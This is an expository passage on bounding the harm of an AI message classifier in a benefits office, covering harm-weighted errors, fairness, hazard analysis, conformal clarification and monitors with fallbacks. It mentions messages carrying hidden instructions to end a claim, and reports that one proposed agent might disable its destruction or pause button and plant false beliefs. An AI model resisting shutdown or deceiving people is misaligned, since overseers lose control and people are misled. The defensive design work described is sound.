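The designers had expected the first component to matter more than the third. The experiment on 1,000 photographs was worth the $1,850 it cost, because it showed that they were about to improve the wrong one.

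Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component had wrongly listed a computer. With a corrected list, the program wrote a caption about a person, because the second component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely. Correcting only the verbs in the lists slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. Correcting the model could likewise make the office's results worse if its staff had added rows to the table to make up for the model's recurring errors.

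### Weighting errors by harm

To find out how often the model causes bad decisions, the office has people label a sample of messages and compares their labels with the model's. It records the comparison in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the model assigned. Each cell shows the share of messages with the row's label that the model gave the column's label. With eight labels, the table has 64 cells, 56 of which represent mistakes.

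These mistakes differ in seriousness, so the office gives each a harm score and calculates

expected harm = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(i) × P(j | i) × L(i, j)

Here P(i) is the share of messages whose true label is i, P(j | i) is the share of those messages that the model labels j, and L(i, j) is the harm of labelling a message j when its true label is i. The two Σ signs add up the result for every pair of labels.

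Suppose the model misreads 2% of appeals as general questions, with a harm of 500 each, and 10% of general questions as complaints, with a harm of 5 each. The expected harm is 0.02 × 500 = 10 per appeal and 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 per question. If 10% of 10,000 messages are appeals and 40% are general questions, the model misreads 20 appeals and 400 questions. Misreading the appeals does a total harm of 10,000, five times as much as misreading the questions, although correcting the questions would raise the model's accuracy more.

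The lawyers may well disagree about the 500, but they don't need an exact number. Missed appeals remain the bigger problem as long as each does more than 100 points of harm. The error rate is uncertain too. If the office checked 200 appeals and found four misread, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 5%, which gives an expected harm of 4 to 25 points per appeal. Even 4 points is eight times the harm per question.

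Researchers in speech processing have long used this calculation to evaluate systems that recognise speakers or languages. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that P(i) does not have to come from the test sample. The office can therefore collect 200 messages of each kind, including rare ones such as withdrawals, and then set P(i) to each kind's real share of messages.

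The replay can make the harm scores more precise by showing which records get the same decision under two different labels. For those records, the harm of confusing the two labels is zero. The matrix can also include messages that the model declines to classify, an option that *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes. Sending an appeal to a clerk as "unclear" might have a harm score of 3, for the delay and the clerk's time.

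### Comparing groups and wordings

Expected harm is an average, so it would not show that the model recognised 97% of one group's appeals and 88% of another's. To detect such gaps, the office needs a separate matrix for each slice of its messages, such as those in a dialect, from phone calls or from people over 70. Comparing every cell for every slice would produce false alarms. With 20 slices and 64 cells in each matrix, there are 1,280 comparisons, and about 64 would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the differences were real. The office should therefore choose the few comparisons that matter beforehand, including missed appeals.

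Slices also can't separate the effect of how people write from the effect of what they write about. If one group has more complicated cases, the model may make more mistakes on that group's messages whatever the wording. Testers can avoid this problem with matched pairs, writing the same request in two ways and giving both versions to the model. Both versions have the same correct label, so only the wording can explain a systematic difference in the model's output.

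Suppose the office tests 200 appeals, each in standard English and in a dialect. The model misses 14 only in the dialect version and 4 only in the standard version. The other 182 give the same result in both versions, so they are no evidence of a difference. If wording had no effect, each of the 18 misses would be equally likely to occur in either version, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would be about 3%. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

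Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, used matched pairs to test email assistants. A language model rewrote each request in ten styles, and a rule-based program converted it into four varieties of English. Automatic checks discarded any version that changed a number or asked for something else. These were the results for GPT-5.6 Terra, their main model, on three sets of tasks:

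| Wording | Answering questions from old emails | Conversations with tools | Office email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, success rate | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2 points | −22.4 points | −10.7 points |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |

An indirect request hints at what the person wants, as when the claimant wrote that she wanted "someone to look at this again". Indirect wording was the only style that significantly lowered performance in all three tests.

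The assistants failed mainly by doing too little, and missed appeals are the same kind of failure. In the office email tasks, formal wording raised the share of cases in which the assistant took no action from 0.4% to 12.2%. The share with unwanted changes fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, so an office that counted only wrong actions would have recorded an improvement.

Chen and colleagues applied every dialect feature the program could fit in, so the dialect results show a worst case rather than the effect of ordinary writing. The conversation test had only 50 conversations, and even a "concise" version meant to be neutral lowered success by nine points. Still, the most accurate of the three models they compared had significant drops under the most conditions, so an office can't assume that a more accurate model will be less sensitive to wording.

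Research on Bavarian dialects addresses intent recognition more directly. Krückl, Blaschke and Plank (2025), in *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks*, report that models that do well in widely used languages perform poorly on dialect, where spelling varies and training data are scarce. Their best method improved intent recognition by 5.1 percentage points and slot filling by 8.4. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) found that results for standard German don't necessarily hold for Bavarian. An office in Munich should therefore test its own callers' speech rather than rely on a supplier's figures for standard German.

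### Fair parts in an unfair whole

Testing each component separately is not enough, even if every one passes. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that components which are fair alone can be unfair together. They call a component fair if it gives similar people similar chances, or in symbols

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

where p is a person's chance of a good outcome and D measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task.

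Dwork and Ilvento's main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.8, which is fair. A shop also bids, with probability 0.7 for the first person and 0.2 for the second. This is fair for the shop's purpose because the first is more likely to buy household goods. If the shop wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dwork and Ilvento showed that for any two tasks in which people differ, some pair of fair components will produce an unfair result like this, whatever rule decides between them.

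Another of the paper's examples, applied to the benefits office, shows that two groups with equal recognition rates for one message can have unequal rates over two. Suppose the model recognises 75% of appeals from the north and 75% from the south. In the north, every claimant has a 75% chance of being recognised. In the south, the model always recognises appeals from half the claimants and has a 50% chance of recognising each appeal from the other half. If everyone writes twice, with independent results, the chance that the model recognises at least one message in the north is 1 − 0.25², or 93.75%. In the south it is 100% for half the claimants and 75% for the rest, an average of 87.5%.

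The gap reverses if a claimant needs two components to succeed, for example a speech recogniser and then the intent identifier, each with the same chances as before. The north's success rate is then 0.75², or 56.25%, and the south's is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. So two components that each have equal success rates for both groups can disadvantage either group, depending on how the designers connect them.

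Dwork and Ilvento regard the gap after two chances as partly a technicality, because the second chance brings individuals closer together. The best-served and worst-served claimants were 50 points apart after one message and 25 after two. An office that monitored only group averages would see a new inequality, even though every claimant's chance had risen or stayed at 100%.

Designers can also combine components that look unfair into a fair system, so testing a component on its own can't show whether the whole system is fair. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) studies systems in which one step selects a group of people and the next scores them. A person's score may then depend on who else was selected. For instance, if an official ranks each day's appeals by urgency, a filter that delays some of them changes the ranking of the others. The office therefore has to test complete cases,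 from the message to the decision, as well as single components.

### Looking for accidents across components

The previous tests start with components and their outputs. Hazard analysis, which engineers developed for weapons, aircraft and power stations, also covers people, deadlines and office routines.

One of the oldest methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), lists the ways each part could fail. Analysts score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and the difficulty of noticing it, then multiply the three scores. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes an example in which an AI model is one step in a hospital's routine. A network failure during data transfer gets 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. A wrong prediction from a model that isn't robust gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest score in the example, mainly because staff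 would be unlikely to notice it. A misread appeal would probably score high for the same reason.

The multiplication is convenient but rough. A failure with a severity of 10 and a frequency of 2 gets the same score as one with a severity of 2 and a frequency of 10, although the office might accept only the second. The method also covers only the failures that people think of. The office could start with the list in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), which gives 15 failures for software built on language models, including version drift.

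FMEA is a way to find parts that could fail, but an accident can happen without any part failing. For example, if the model's instructions make "general question" the default for unclear messages, a claimant can miss her deadline even though every component did what its designers specified.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, is meant to find such cases. According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), analysts begin with a loss, which here is the claimant losing her right to appeal. They identify the conditions that could lead to it, such as a deadline passing while an appeal is still unregistered. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and who gets feedback, look for actions that would be unsafe in some situation, and work out how each could happen. The diagram for this case would show that the claimant gets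 no feedback about her label.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied STPA to an assistant that recommends hiking trails through ChatGPT. They considered 20 groups of people with an interest in it and found 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One hazard was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. They checked the safeguards against a list of six ways an action can go wrong: it may be missing, incorrect, badly timed, out of order, too long or cut short. They discovered that their own proposal for a monitoring dashboard was naive, because nothing ensured that anybody would look at it.

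Such an analysis can lead to precise rules. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) imagine a calendar agent whose user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells her colleagues why. From this hazard, the researchers derived the rule that an email must not contain information that is private from its recipient. A second rule requires the agent to notify every participant after a change, so it can't protect privacy by saying nothing.

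Doshi and colleagues then wrote a formal model of the agent and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the agent had no rules but found none once the rules were added, and harmless sequences were still possible. The search resembles the office's replay, applied to an agent that can take several actions in a row. The result applies to the formal model, since the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules, and it depends on private data being tagged correctly.

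Hazard analysis takes a lot of work. Rismani and colleagues met monthly with researchers for eight months for one of their three case studies, an insulin system. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest hazards, which took a few minutes and cost less than $2, but people still had to judge which ones mattered. The office's assistant is much simpler than the system in either example. If the table has eight possible actions, the six-point checklist produces 48 questions, which a lawyer, a clerk and someone from an advice centre could probably work through in a few days.

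Using a language model for the analysis adds another opaque component. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool of this kind. The hazards included unlogged calls to the model, results attributed to different model versions without notice, and reports emailed while the tool's own checks still showed errors.

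## Bounding the risk

After finding the components that can cause bad decisions, the benefits office needs upper limits on the harm those components can do. An average-case bound limits how often a component errs, while a worst-case bound limits the harm it can do even if its errors occur where they cause the most damage.

Suppose the language model mislabels one message in 5,000. If the errors are random, most do little harm. But if the model mislabels only messages that contain a hidden instruction to end somebody's claim, every error threatens a person's housing benefit. The error rate can be the same in both cases, so an average-case bound can't distinguish them.

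### From wrong labels to wrong decisions

Let m be a message, t its correct label with the correct slots, and c the case record. If the rule table g is correct and always gives the same decision for the same input, then

P(g(f(m), c) ≠ g(t, c)) ≤ P(f(m) ≠ t)

The chance of a wrong decision is at most the chance of a wrong label, because whenever f(m) equals t, the table receives the correct input and gives the correct decision. An opaque decider would add errors of its own, which the office could estimate only by testing. This bound also holds within any group of claimants and for any kind of message, so if the model mislabels 3% of appeals, at most 3% of appeals lead to a wrong decision. The bound assumes that the case record is accurate.

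When several opaque components work in sequence, the overall error rate is at most the sum of their individual error rates. If the speech recogniser changes the meaning of 2% of calls and the intent identifier gives at most 3% of calls a label that doesn't fit the transcript, at most 5% of calls contain an error. This limit holds even if the errors are related. Multiplying success rates gives a slightly tighter limit, for example 13% instead of 14% for seven answers that are each wrong 2% of the time, but it requires the errors to be independent.

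### What a flawless test establishes

If the office tests the model on n random messages and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, the same as for an opaque decider. For 3,000 messages, the limit is about 0.1%.

That figure covers all messages together. If a tenth of them are appeals, and a fifth of the appeals come from group B, whose members write in a dialect or a second language, the same flawless test establishes much less about the people most at risk:

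| Messages in the flawless test | Number | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Appeals | 300 | 1.0% |
| Appeals from group B | 60 | 4.9% |

If the office tested 200 of group B's appeals and found no errors, the last figure would fall to 1.5%. With one error, it would be about 2.4%. To reach 0.1%, the office would need to test 3,000 appeals without finding an error. If group B sends 200 a year, collecting them would take 15 years, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

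The test also becomes less reliable if the office repeats it on several versions of the model's instructions. Suppose the office tests ten versions, each with a true error rate of 0.1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 messages without an error, so there is a 40% chance that at least one does. The office should choose a version first and then test it on messages it did not use to make the choice.

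These limits no longer hold if the messages or the model change. Suppose parliament creates a new benefit, 5% of messages now concern it, and the model mislabels 40% of those. The overall error rate rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times the limit the office established. A supplier's update also invalidates the limits, even if it improves the model on average. Ordinary testing sets no limit on the model's error rate on messages written by an attacker.

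### Asking when the model is unsure

Instead of accepting the model's error rate, the office can have the assistant ask a question when two labels are plausible. It then needs a rule for when to ask and which labels to offer. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, derive such a rule from conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of labels. If C(m) is the set for message m and α is the error rate that the designers will tolerate, the method guarantees

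P(t is in C(m)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the office chooses α = 2% and has people label 999 past messages. For each message it computes a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model was badly wrong. The office sorts the scores and takes the 980th smallest, say 0.90. For a new message, the set contains every label whose score is at most 0.90, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.10.

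The claimant who wrote "My rent went up in January and your letter of 3 March still uses the old figure" might get probabilities of 0.55 for a change of circumstances, 0.36 for an appeal, 0.06 for a general question and 0.03 for everything else. Her set contains the first two labels, so the assistant asks whether she wants to report her new rent or challenge the decision of 3 March. It should also offer "both", because the method assumes that every message has exactly one correct label and hers may have two.

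Poor probabilities from the model make the sets larger but don't weaken the guarantee. If the new message comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 98% chance of being among the lowest 980.

In den Hengst and colleagues' procedure, the program acts at once if the set has one label. If the set is too large, it asks the user to rephrase or passes the message to a human. Otherwise it asks the user to choose among the labels in the set. Den Hengst and colleagues advise against offering more than seven options, and because a long list of intents allows a huge number of combinations, they use a language model to word the question. With eight labels and two or three options per question, there are 84 combinations, so the office could write every question in advance.

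The researchers tested the method on seven collections of messages. These are four of the results:

| Messages | Intents | Target | Correct intent in the set | Only one intent in the set | Average options | Rejected as too ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 150 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| Insurance | 175 | 98% | 98% | 87% | 3.0 | 3% |
| Banking, in English | 77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
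| Banking, in Dutch | 61 | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

The last row is probably the best guide for a public office, because it comes from real use in industry. The method met its target there, but the target was lower, and the program could act without asking a question on only about a quarter of the messages. Always offering the five most likely intents would have achieved the same 91%, but with a longer question for every customer.

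Coverage holds only on average, so it can be much lower for one group of users than for another. If group A sends 80% of messages and group B sends 20%, coverage of 99.5% for A and 92% for B averages to 98%. Den Hengst and colleagues also tried versions that adapt the set size to the message's difficulty, but the simple version gave the shortest questions, and they chose it in every experiment.

The office can improve on the average without asking anybody which group they belong to, by calibrating each label separately. For "appeal", it uses only past messages that really were appeals, which gives

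P("appeal" is in C(m), given that the claimant wants to appeal) ≥ 1 − α

It could then choose α = 0.5% for appeals and 5% for complaints. The stricter setting needs at least 199 past appeals, because with fewer, the method can meet its guarantee only by including "appeal" in every set. Among appeals, coverage for group B may still be below average.

The method does not help with a request that fits none of the labels, such as the one from the claimant in hospital who needed three more weeks. Ideally, such requests would produce a large, uncertain set, but on one benchmark the ordinary version was almost useless at spotting them. It scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 means catching every unlisted request with no false alarms. Tuning the settings on examples of unlisted requests raised the score to 0.91, but den Hengst and colleagues expect those settings to produce more and longer questions in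 ordinary use.

Clarification can also let more information through the interface. Eight labels have 255 possible non-empty sets, so a set can carry almost eight bits, compared with three for a single label. A rule table that acted on the whole set would give the model more influence. The assistant avoids this if it uses the set only to ask the claimant a question and passes the answer to the table.

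### Limits on what a label can do

A worst-case bound has to hold no matter which messages the model gets wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for building systems this way. Traditional safety engineering requires near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they want designers to trust the AI components as little as possible and guard them with several layers of simpler systems, some built from conventional software that engineers can vouch for. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they criticize the shift in attention from the safe use of AI to "safe AI".

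The label set already gives the office one such bound, because a single label can lead to at most eight decisions for a given case record. Adding the date slot gives 24 relevant inputs for a claimant with two past decisions. Two messages then allow up to 24² = 576 input sequences, and three allow up to 13,824. Many of these sequences lead to the same outcome, but each new message is another chance for the worst decision on the list to occur.

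The bound also limits the harm to each claimant but not the number of claimants harmed. A model that errs selectively could harm a particular group, for example by labelling messages from one neighbourhood as withdrawals. The office can limit the total with a counter in ordinary software. If claimants normally withdraw six claims a day, the program could stop after 20 and call a clerk, so that no failure of the model affects more than 20 people before the clerk checks.

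The two bounds can be combined. If p is the upper limit on the error rate and L is the harm of the worst reachable decision, the expected harm per message is at most p × L. With p = 0.1% and L = 1,000 points for wrongly ending somebody's payments, the limit is one point. If the office changes the table so that the worst decision causes 50 points of harm, the limit falls to 0.05. The new value of L holds even when an update or an attacker has made p invalid, so effort is usually better spent on reducing L.

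To lower L, the office rewrites the rows with the worst consequences:

| Situation | Old decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| Label "withdrawal of a claim" | End the payments | Send a form, and end the payments 14 days after the claimant returns it |
| Label "appeal", more than 30 days after the decision | Refuse to register the appeal | Pass the original message to a clerk |
| Label "general question", with a decision in the last 30 days | Send the information page | Send the page with the appeal deadline on top, and keep the message as a possible appeal |

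A label alone can no longer end a payment or refuse an appeal. This protects against hidden instructions as well as ordinary errors, much as CaMeL does by separating reading data from choosing actions.

The new row for general questions addresses harm from inaction. Limits on permitted actions stop an agent from doing harm, but the claimant who wrote on 20 March could still lose her appeal because the office did nothing. To limit the harm from omissions, the table needs a protective step that depends only on the case record. If every claimant with a recent decision gets the deadline in the reply, the model can't remove that protection by choosing the wrong label. The office's lawyers would need to decide whether it may later treat 20 March, the date of her message, as the date of her appeal.

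### Confirmation, delay and undo

Suppose the assistant asks each claimant to confirm its reading of her message, with buttons for yes and no. If the model misreads a share p of appeals and claimants catch a share d of those errors, a share p × (1 − d) of appeals remain misread. With p = 3%, the office would lose 0.6% of appeals if claimants caught 80% of the errors and 2.1% if they caught 30%.

Published values of d for this kind of message are hard to find. The experiments on clarification questions don't provide one because they measured whether the right intent was among the options, not whether people picked it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that automation bias weakens human review, but most such concerns are about officials who supervise a machine all day. A claimant reading about her own rent has more reason to pay attention, though she may not know the office's terms.

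The office could measure d by asking volunteers to write requests in their own words, showing some of them a wrong confirmation and counting how many object. With 200 wrong confirmations, the result would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The wording of the confirmation probably matters a great deal, because "We have recorded your message as a general question" sounds harmless, while "We will not review our decision of 3 March" makes clear what the sender stands to lose.

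Asking claimants to confirm a model's reading can do more damage than the errors it is meant to catch. Of 1,000 appeals, a model with a 3% miss rate reads 970 correctly. If the office registers an appeal only after the claimant says "yes", and 10% of claimants never answer, it loses 97 appeals that the model read correctly, more than three times the 30 it misread. The default when a claimant doesn't answer should therefore be safe. The office should register an appeal at once and let the claimant cancel it, but process a withdrawal only after she confirms it.

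A delay gives other people time to notice a mistake. If a letter announces that payments will end in 14 days, the claimant, a relative or an adviser may object before the payments stop. But a claimant who really has found work then receives two more weeks of benefit, which she may have to repay. Where a delay is impractical, the office can keep the information needed to reverse the decision, such as the old payment details and the original message. Reversing the decision doesn't always undo its effects, such as an eviction that happened while the payments were stopped.

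### A second reader

The office could also have two models read each message and send it to a clerk if either of them detects an appeal. If each model misses 3% of appeals and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.09%. But models trained on similar text tend to have trouble with the same messages. With correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both miss an appeal is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

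which is 0.38% for ρ = 0.1 and 1.5% for ρ = 0.5. If the two models fail on exactly the same messages, it is 3% and the second reader is worthless.

Nobody can determine ρ from the models' design. Using different suppliers or methods makes independence more plausible but doesn't prove it, so Bloomfield and Rushby are cautious about using diversity to argue for safety. Without testing the pair, the office can claim only the error rate of the better model. To claim that fewer than 0.1% of appeals are missed by both models, it would have to test the pair on about 3,000 appeals, the same number it would need for a single model.

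A phrase-spotting program like AT&T's might be a better second reader than another language model. It would miss many indirect requests, including "I want someone to look at this again". But it doesn't follow instructions, so it would still find the words "I wish to appeal" in a pasted letter even if the letter included a hidden instruction to ignore them. Using two readers does produce more false alarms. If each reader wrongly detects an appeal in 1% of the 9,000 other messages a month, clerks get up to 180 extra messages.

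### Monitors with a simple fallback

Control engineers faced a similar problem when they wanted to use advanced controllers that nobody had fully verified. In the Simplex architecture, the advanced controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches to a simple, well-understood controller when the system approaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. An aircraft can fly with an experimental autopilot this way, provided the monitor switches early enough.

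The office's simple controller is a clerk who reads messages. The monitor could be a short program that runs every night and looks for claimants who received a decision in the last 30 days, have written since, and have no registered appeal. It passes their messages to the clerk on the 20th day after the decision, and any later messages immediately. For the decision of 3 March, the switch to the clerk happens on 23 March, ten days before the deadline.

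The right day to switch depends on how quickly clerks can work. If 400 messages are waiting and clerks read 50 a day, they need eight working days to clear the queue, so with weekends in between, switching on the 20th day could be too late. The monitor has to account for the length of the queue, just as an aircraft's monitor has to account for speed as well as height.

This monitor works because it uses dates and never the label. If it searched for unregistered messages with the label "appeal", it would miss every appeal that the model had failed to label. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that in self-driving vehicles and similar systems, engineers can't assure a guard that relies on the same unverified perception as the system it guards. For example, a simple braking rule gives no protection if it relies on a neural network that fails to detect an obstacle.

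The office can make this mistake without noticing. If the spam filter deletes a message before anything records its arrival, the monitor has no trace of it. The software should therefore store every message with its time of arrival before any opaque component processes it. It should also match messages to case records by reference number or login, because a model that guessed the sender's identity would be another unverified part that the monitor depended on.

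### Contracts and model checking

When no independent source of information exists, a proof about the whole system has to include an assumption about the opaque part. Researchers who verify vehicles with cameras call such an assumption a perception contract. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop, and the contract requires the camera's distance estimate to be within three metres of the truth. If the car brakes whenever the estimate is 43 metres or less, it always brakes with at least 40 metres left. To complete the proof, somebody still has to show by testing that the estimates are this accurate in rain and at night.

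When a model outputs labels rather than measurements, a contract can list which mistakes are tolerable. For an appeal, the office might allow the labels "appeal", "complaint" and "unclear", as long as a person reads all three kinds of message in time. The office then only needs to check in the table that each allowed label leads to an acceptable decision, and test how often the model stays within the contract. A model that often confuses appeals with complaints would fail an ordinary accuracy test but might still fulfil the contract.

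Model checking goes further by examining every state a system can reach. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to language models that choose actions themselves, a more central role than reading messages. The paper's program describes the current state to the model in words, turns the answer into an action and records every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. A second program, Storm, then calculates the exact probability of an accident.

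In one task, a model has to cross a frozen lake on a grid of 16 squares without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so it moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. Four of the five small models had a 96% to 98% chance of falling in, compared with 18% for a network trained on the task. The fifth, a version of Mistral, had no chance of falling in, but it could reach only four squares and so could never get to the goal, which was at least six moves away. These results are consistent with a model that always answers "up" and slides along the top edge. It passed the safety check because it didn't cross the lake, so an office that checked only for wrongful decisions might approve an assistant that never registers anything.

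The results are exact, but only for a model that always gives the same answer in the same state. Gross and colleagues ensured this by fixing the models' random numbers. Their method also requires a model with no memory of earlier steps, and it can be slow. One model that reasons at length before answering took over four hours on the lake's 17 states, and any update would require a new check.

Because the office can't list every message that claimants might write, it can leave the language model out of the check and have the checker assume that any label may come back at any time. On each of the 30 days before a deadline, either no message arrives or one arrives with one of eight labels, which makes 9³⁰ possible histories. The checker merges histories that lead to the same situation. If all that matters is the day, whether a message is waiting for a clerk and whether the office has registered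 an appeal, there are only 31 × 2 × 2 = 124 situations. The checker can then prove that, if the clerks keep up, no timely message passes the deadline without a registered appeal or a clerk's attention. Like the replay of stored records, this proof remains valid if the model changes, but it also covers sequences that have never occurred.

### Agents that don't guess what a person wants

Every method so far is meant to limit the damage from a wrong guess about somebody's intent. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's agent is designed to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they may have. It avoids guessing by considering a wide range of possible goals without forming a belief about which ones a person has.

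Heitzig and Potham tried this in a small simulated world. A person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot was not told which square the person wanted to reach, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, because the open door gave the person access to more squares.

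The agent still has to respond to requests, which it does by making commitments, such as labelling a button and promising what pressing it will do. In the equations, people expect the worst action that the agent's commitments still allow, so the agent gains by ruling actions out. It also has a reason to ask before it obeys. In a minimal example with a patient person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, it asks her to confirm twice. If her mistakes were independent, the chance of three wrong answers in a row would be 0.1%. The agent hesitates longer over irreversible actions because they would end her ability to change her mind, but it does eventually obey, because her choice only counts if it can take effect.

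The same mathematics leads to behaviour that few people would want. The robot might disable a button that destroys it, and perhaps its pause button too if it estimates that it is very helpful. It might give people false beliefs about one another when that makes them more successful. Heitzig and Potham suggest that some of these effects could be acceptable or adjustable, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. Their experiment had one person, one door and a correct model of the world. An agent with a wrong model of what people can do would still cause harm, even without misreading anyone's wishes.

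The office can apply the idea without the equations. Its deadline notice preserves the option to appeal for every claimant with a recent decision, whether or not she wants to use it. This works for protective steps that cost little and rule out no options. But the office eventually has to register an appeal or close a claim for some claimants and not others, and to do that it needs to know what each one wants.

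### The assistant with all its bounds

Suppose the office combines these measures. The software stores each message before any model reads it. The language model returns a set of labels, calibrated separately for appeals, and if the set has more than one label, the claimant chooses between them with buttons. No label alone can end a payment or refuse an appeal. The nightly monitor passes unregistered messages to a clerk before the deadline, and a counter halts withdrawals when their number is unusual.

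In a typical month, 1,000 claimants send timely appeals. Suppose ten of these are still unrecognised after the model and the clarification question. Another 600 claimants write within 30 days of a decision for other reasons, so the monitor sends 610 messages to clerks. At three minutes each, reading them takes about 30 hours. If clerks miss 5% of the ten appeals, they would miss one every two months on average. However, these ten are probably the hardest to understand, and if clerks miss 30% of them, they would miss three a month.

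Suppose an update breaks the model, and it labels every message a general question. The monitor sends all 1,600 messages to clerks, who need 80 hours to read them and miss 5% of the appeals, or 50. This worst-case bound holds only if the clerks have 80 hours. If they have only 40, half the messages stay unread and about 500 people may miss their deadline. A monitor therefore also needs to raise an alarm when the queue grows too quickly.

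Even then, some risks have no bound. The monitor can't help a claimant whose decision is missing from the record, or whose message the software can't match to a case because she wrote from her daughter's email account without a reference number. Nobody knows how many claimants will ignore a clarification question, choose the wrong button or give up. Some of these claimants will call if the office prints a phone number on every letter.

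The largest gap concerns needs that have no deadline. If a claimant writes that she has no money for food until Friday, the model may label her message "payment enquiry", and she may get a page about payment dates. Nothing in her case record distinguishes her from other people who ask when their money will arrive, so no monitor that works from the record can find her. The office can add a label for emergencies and test how often the model uses it correctly, but that gives her only an average-case bound, which holds only as long as people in her position write the way they did in the test.
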